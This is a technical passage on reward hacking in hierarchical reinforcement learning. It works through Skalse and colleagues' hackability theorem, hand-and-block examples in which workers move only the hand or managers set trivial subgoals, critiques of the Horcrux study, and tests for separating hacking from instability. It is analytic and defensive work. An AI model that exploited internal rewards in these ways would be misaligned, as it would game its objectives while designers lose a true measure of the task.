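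In the audit, the codes have moved by 0.8 on average and a typical subgoal is 2.0 away, so the error in a stored goal is 40 percent of the distance to the subgoal. If the error lies along the path, the worker stops short or overshoots by that amount. If it lies at right angles to the path, the worker sets off about 22 degrees in the wrong direction. Moving the block by two positions changes its code by only about 0.2, so the drift is four times as large as the signal that should make the worker carry the block there.

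The damage depends on how the codes move. If every code shifts by 0.8 in the same direction, a stored goal vector points to the wrong place, but a displacement such as "two to the right" stays correct. A rotation makes both wrong. The evaluator can fit the shift, rotation and change of scale that best map the old codes onto the new ones. Any remaining movement is a change in how the states lie relative to one another, which may be an improvement, for instance if the encoder has begun to represent the block.

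A collapsed encoder doesn't drift at all, so low drift doesn't prove that an encoder is good. The evaluator should also check for aliasing by comparing the codes of pairs such as (4, 2) and (4, 4).

### Looking at decoded goals

If the agent has a decoder, the evaluator can turn goals back into images or positions and inspect them. In the audit, this could help explain the 85 percent result for doing nothing. If most decoded goals look just like the current state, the manager is setting trivial goals. If most put the block further right, the threshold is too loose. A random sample of goals is better for this than a few striking ones.

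A decoded image shows only the manager's goal, because the decoder's only input is the goal vector, which the manager chooses before the worker's first action. For the goal (8, 0.8), the image shows the hand and block at 8 whether the worker carried the block there, moved only the hand, or stayed where it was. The evaluator has to compare this image with a camera image from the end of the worker's attempt. Decoding the final state's code instead is unsafe, because if the encoder has discarded information about the block, the decoder may draw the block where it usually is in successful runs.

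A decoded image can also leave out part of the goal. When Director controls a walking robot, its decoded goals show the body leaning forward with both feet off the ground. Hafner and colleagues think the goal vectors probably specify a high speed too, which a still image can't show. They suggest that people could use decoded goals to investigate failures afterwards, or watch them while the agent runs and intervene if needed. Comparisons between checkpoints need some care, however, because the manager's goals can change as the worker improves. In the maze, Director's manager set more intermediate goals early in training and more distant ones later, when the worker could reach them.

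When goals decode to positions, the evaluator can count badly placed goals instead of judging images. *CriticJEPA* did this for 24 tasks that its planner solved in some runs and failed in others, so differences in task difficulty can't easily explain the result. In failed runs, 14.3 percent of the subgoals were within 0.8 metres of a wall and 2.34 percent were inside one, and both kinds were more common than in successful runs. This suggests that bad subgoals contributed to the failures. But a robot already stuck against a wall may also receive subgoals near that wall, so some of the bad subgoals could be a result of the failure.

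## What the failures show about self-generated objectives

The hand-and-block audit covered one trained agent. A more general question is whether any internal reward that differs from the task reward is safe to maximise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gives a definition and a theorem that help answer it.

### When a reward is hackable

Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

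J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Replacing π with π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. This is the case when both rewards rank all policies in the same order, which Skalse and colleagues call equivalence, or when one reward is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return.

Their main theorem rules out all other cases if the set of policies is rich enough. A set is rich enough if it contains some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ slightly from that policy's. Any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on such a set are equivalent. The set of all policies that depend only on the current state meets this condition. The set of policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best also meets it, so considering only good policies doesn't help. The theorem assumes that there are finitely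 many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that rewards depend only on the current transition.

The proof relies on the return being a sum, J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a), where F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. For two reward functions, some small change in these counts raises one return and lowers the other, unless one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A rich set of policies includes two whose counts differ by such a change.

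In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean three rooms, and its owner values each at 1. If the robot must make a definite choice of rooms, rewarding only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the reward never ranks one choice above another that the owner values more. If the robot can also choose at random, the reward can be hacked. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.9 earns 0.9 and is worth 0.9 to the owner, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 but is worth 1. For finite sets of policies, at least two of which behave differently, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward has a non-trivial, non-equivalent reward that is unhackable with respect to it. A designer still has to find that reward. Rewarding only the attic fails even without random choices, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

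### The theorem on the track

The theorem applies to a distance-based internal reward while the subgoal and the encoder stay fixed, because the reward then depends only on the state the worker reaches. If the encoder is still learning, each version defines a different reward.

Suppose the manager's subgoal is to have both the hand and the block at 8, and it keeps that subgoal for ten steps, without discounting. The table compares four workers under two encoders. The first encoder is φ = (hand, 0.1 × block), with straight-line distance to the subgoal. The second copies the state and measures distance by adding the hand's gap from the subgoal to the block's.

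| Worker's behaviour | Internal reward, block scaled by 0.1 | Internal reward, state copied | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers the block at once | −28.1 | −55 | 1 |
| Waits one step, then delivers the block | −36.2 | −69 | 1 |
| Moves only the hand to 8 and stays there | −30.2 | −88 | 0 |
| Carries the block to 7 and stops | −31.1 | −61 | 0 |

With the scaled encoder, waiting one step lowers the internal reward by 8.0, while leaving the block behind lowers it by only 2.1 in total. The worker that moves only the hand therefore gets a higher internal reward but a lower task reward than the one that delivers late, which makes the rewards hackable. Copying the state corrects the order of these two workers, but stopping at 7 still gets a higher internal reward than delivering late. As the theorem predicts, a better encoder removes some reversals but not all.

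Which behavior earns more also depends on how long the subgoal lasts. The worker that leaves the block behind loses another 0.6 with every further step, so the late delivery earns more if the subgoal lasts at least 20 steps. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* uses the squared distance in the worker's reward. On the track, squaring reduces the loss to 0.36 per step and widens the initial gap, so the late delivery would earn more only after about 180 steps.

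Under both encoders, however, the worker that delivers immediately earns the most. The policy that maximizes a hackable reward can therefore still complete the task, and Skalse and colleagues describe hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes that one cannot infer from hackability whether the policy an agent learns does well or badly.

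Unhackability isn't a sensible target for a designer either. A fully collapsed encoder gives every policy the same internal reward, which is unhackable because it is trivial, but also useless. An internal reward equivalent to the task reward would teach the worker the whole task instead of a part that the manager can reuse. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point. Its subtasks include the task reward and add a bonus for stopping in states with a certain feature. Sutton, Machado and colleagues keep the value of stopping different from the agent's estimate of future task reward, because otherwise solving the subtask would probably add nothing. So a useful internal reward will almost always be hackable, and the designer has to ask how likely training is to find the bad policies.

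*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Given a reference policy under which the measured and true rewards are correlated, the measured reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. Both encoders in the table meet this definition. If an encoder omits the block, the worker earns the same reward for delivering the block as for moving only the hand, so the result depends on how the worker breaks the tie.

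*Correlated Proxies* also proves a lower bound on the improvement in true reward when training penalises departures from the reference policy. The result is hard to apply to a worker that starts from scratch, because its random early behaviour is a poor reference.

### Does a learned hierarchy leave less to get right?

Hafner and colleagues argue that writing subtasks or dense rewards by hand is laborious and error-prone, citing a robot that needed ten reward terms just to walk forward. They think learning from sparse task rewards takes less human effort and leaves less room for reward hacking, but that reward hacking remains possible and will need attention once hierarchical agents are more powerful and work around people. Director used the same settings in all its experiments, from Atari games to simulated robots, which supports the claim about effort.

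But those settings include the max-cosine reward, the goal autoencoder's training objective, the weight of the novelty bonus and the eight-step interval between goals, all chosen by people. Klissarov and colleagues describe a similar pattern in option-discovery methods, many of which give each option its own objective through a reward function. *Hierarchical Decision Making with Structured Policies* (2026) similarly concludes that when an agent's lower level solves an optimisation problem at each step, that level's objective needs careful design to avoid short-sighted decisions, even if the learned subgoal is feasible. This is particularly true when the subgoal has fewer dimensions than the state.

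One response is to learn the distance as well. *TLDR* (2024) points out that defining the distance to a goal often takes knowledge of the domain. Its encoder instead learns to place states apart according to the number of steps between them, and its worker receives

‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(s′) − φ(g)‖,

the reduction in distance from one step to the next. Added up over an episode, this is the initial distance minus the final one.

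An accurate distance of this kind would remove the main error on the track without the designer having to specify that the block matters. The worker needs eight steps to bring the hand and block to 8 from (0, 2), but twelve from (8, 2), because the hand has to go back six positions and return with the block. A worker that delivers the block therefore earns 8, and one that moves only the hand earns 8 − 12 = −4.

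However, the encoder can learn the figure of twelve steps only from experience in which the block moves. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* also found that a worker could perform badly even when its encoder accurately captured distances in time. The designer no longer has to write the distance, but still has to make sure the encoder learns it correctly.

A learned hierarchy reduces the number of decisions a designer makes for each new task, but a mistake in a decision shared across tasks can affect all of them. Such a mistake is also harder to spot in a goal vector than in a written rule such as "the block must be within one position of 4". A learned hierarchy is most attractive to someone who has many tasks and an independent way to check the results.

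Director's experiments don't measure its effect on reward hacking, because the agents it was compared with, DreamerV2 and Plan2Explore, also had no hand-written intermediate rewards. A direct test would give the same tasks to agents with hand-written subtask rewards and agents with learned subgoals, then count how often each achieved the intended effects.

### Denser rewards and smaller steps

Zhang suggests that denser rewards give a learning agent a clearer signal but also more ways to cheat. If a designer adds rewards for intermediate steps, tool calls and a judge's approval to the reward for the final result, the agent has four terms to exploit instead of one, and only the final-result term is tied to ground truth.

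In Zhang's collection, the reported improvements over each method's own baseline are typically smaller for methods with rich rewards, such as MALT and SHARP, than for methods with sparse rewards, such as Dr. MAS and Puppeteer. This is weak evidence of cheating, because a small improvement can have many other causes and Zhang says a direct comparison is impossible. He presents the idea as a hypothesis.

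The hypothesis combines how often the agent receives a reward with how many fallible measures contribute to it. More frequent reward is not harmful in itself. On the track, a distance-based reward at every step at least slightly favours carrying the block, while the sparse threshold reward doesn't. A dense reward can even rank policies exactly as the task reward does. This happens in an unending episode if a designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task reward at every step, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. The discounted additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the initial state, so the ranking doesn't change. This result doesn't protect a worker under reward hiding, because the worker doesn't receive the task reward.

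More plausibly, each additional fallible measure adds a risk. For example, Moonshot rewarded its orchestrator for creating subagents and needed a second reward to discourage spurious parallelism.

By contrast, *The Horcrux* (Sahoo and Junkin, 2025) claims that splitting a task into steps reduces reward hacking, and reports a 34 percent reduction with 12 to 25 steps. Its system has a planner, a coordinator and several executors, all small language models in the style of GPT-2. The experiment involved no robots, although the paper's title refers to embodied AI. Sahoo and Junkin trained the system on 1,000 samples of dialogue in which people had stated which of two replies they preferred, and tested it on 50 others.

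Hacking also peaked at around 4 to 8 steps rather than declining steadily, so it was more frequent when a task was split into a moderate number of steps than when it was hardly split at all. Each category of hacking had between 0 and about 25 test samples. With 25 samples per condition, a fall from 12 cases to 8, or about a third, would be only slightly more than one standard error.

The detection method adds further doubt. The researchers classified a pathway through the network as reward hacking when its average activation and a detection score both exceeded thresholds set on validation data. They acknowledge the risk of overfitting, call the link with the number of steps correlational, and say that limited model capacity could explain the pattern. Still, the measured reward was a poor guide to the true reward, since the two had a correlation of −0.283 on the test set.

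Sahoo and Junkin's planner also did not learn by setting goals that the executors were rewarded for reaching, so the result gives little reason to expect that adding a manager or more subgoals would make an agent less likely to hack its reward.

### Could these be ordinary training failures?

A sceptic could attribute most failures of hierarchical agents to unstable learning or poor exploration rather than reward hacking. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why instability is common. The equation for the best action values at one level contains the other level's policy, so the correct values change whenever the other level learns. An agent can then perform badly even though neither level's reward favours bad performance.

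This objection is correct for some failures on the track. The table compares the reward for each failure with the reward for the intended behaviour.

| Failure | Reward for the failure | Reward for the intended behaviour | Effect of better optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker moves only the hand; reward is the negative distance over eight steps | −29.0 | −28.1 | Removes the failure |
| Worker moves only the hand; reward is for coming within 1.0 | Reward on step 8 | Reward on step 8 | Leaves the choice to chance |
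| Worker stays at (4, 4) because the manager has set it again | 0 | −20 | Makes the failure more reliable |
| Manager sets ten trivial subgoals; bonus of 0.1 for each | 1.0 | 0.9 | Makes the failure more reliable |

The last line assumes that the worker reaches 80 percent of useful subgoals and finishes the task 10 percent of the time. If the reward is the negative distance, a worker that moves only the hand has not learned the best policy. Calling this reward hacking is reasonable if the designer counts a small remaining distance as success, but more training should help. It would not help when the failure earns more reward than the intended behaviour.

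*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) also treats instability and faulty objectives as separate problems. Its example is the form of option collapse in which every option lasts a single step. Apart from discounting, the expected reward doesn't depend on how long each option lasts, so stable learning alone wouldn't give the agent a reason to choose longer ones. To prevent the collapse, the paper adds a bonus for varied choices, and its agent did not collapse to single-step options.

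An evaluator can show that optimisation favours an exploit by looking at individual training updates. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) defines an update as reward hacking if it raises the expected return on the training reward and lowers the expected return on the intended one. With the scaled encoder, an update that changes the behaviour from late delivery to moving only the hand would be reward hacking, because it raises the internal reward from −36.2 to −30.2 and lowers the task reward from 1 to 0.

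In a two-level agent, the evaluator should freeze the manager and the encoder, keep training the worker, and measure the internal and task returns from the same starting states. If the internal return repeatedly rises while the task return falls, a change in the manager or encoder can't be the cause. Several training runs are necessary because the result of a single update may be noise.

To test whether poor exploration caused the failure, the evaluator can start with a worker that already delivers the block, but a little slowly, and train it further on the internal reward. If it stops delivering while its internal reward rises, poor exploration doesn't explain the failure, because the worker already knew the intended behaviour. If it keeps delivering and gets faster, while workers trained from scratch never learn to deliver, exploration was probably the problem.

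The evaluator also has to rule out software errors, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a diagnostic table for this. If reward rises but the real measure of success does not, that points to reward hacking. A policy that ignores directions points to an error in how the software executes actions, and behaviour that should be impossible points to an error in the simulator.

Such tests have to continue after the results begin to look good. According to Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues tried nine deliberately imperfect rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning, and optimising five of them led to reward hacking. In some experiments, the measured and true returns rose together at first, then the true return suddenly collapsed while the measured return kept rising.

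The experiments on HIRO, HAC and Director don't separate the explanations in this way. The closest evidence is the planning experiment by Zhang, Mao and colleagues. Training on the solver's success alone made the solver succeed more often but didn't increase the share of faithful translations, though even this comparison was imperfect.

### What the task reward can correct

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposes hierarchical reinforcement learning as a way to supervise agents when feedback is scarce, since only the top level has to learn from that feedback. It adds in a footnote that subagents may act against the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent may act against a person's. It suggests that researchers working on hierarchical agents and on safety could learn from this parallel.

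But a manager's choice of subgoals can change during training, because the task reward keeps measuring the results. A hand-written bonus stays the same until someone edits it, however badly the agent does the task.

Sutton and colleagues give an example with two rooms connected by a doorway. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal in the far room and −1 for each step in a penalty area between its starting position and the doorway. The worker learns to walk through the penalty area if its subtask rewards only the shortest path, but learns to go around it if the subtask includes the task reward.

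In both cases, a planner at the upper level eventually found the best route, with a discounted return of about 0.843. Planning with the shortest-path skill was slower than planning with no skills, so the bad subtask delayed the final result but didn't change it. This planner had an accurate model of the environment and could bypass the skill by choosing single steps, which a manager that acts only through its worker can't do.

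Such a manager can still compensate for some errors by changing its goals. Suppose it outputs bare vectors and the encoder scales the block's position by 0.1. Setting the goal to (8, 8) instead of (8, 0.8) then corresponds to a block at position 80, far beyond the end of the track. Over eight steps, the worker earns 2.0 more for carrying the block than for moving only the hand, compared with 0.9 more under the original goal. If this impossible goal gets the block delivered more often, the task reward will reinforce the manager's use of it.

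The correction works only if the available goals lead to different task rewards. Until the block first reaches 8, every goal earns a task reward of 0. If the encoder drops the block entirely, no goal can make the worker prefer to carry it, and the representation bound doesn't limit the loss. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (2019) gives task reward to both levels, with a separate weight for each, to discourage workers from pursuing their subgoals regardless of the effect on the task. This extends the correction to the worker, but it doesn't help when the task reward is uninformative.

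The task reward also can't reveal its own errors. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a hypothetical version of Atari in which the agent can change the displayed score without changing the real one. If a manager set a higher displayed score as the goal, as Director's did in Pong, the worker could meet it by altering the display. If the task reward came from the real score, the manager would learn that this goal no longer helped. If it came from the display, the internal reward and the task reward would both be high, and an evaluator would have to check the real score to find the error.
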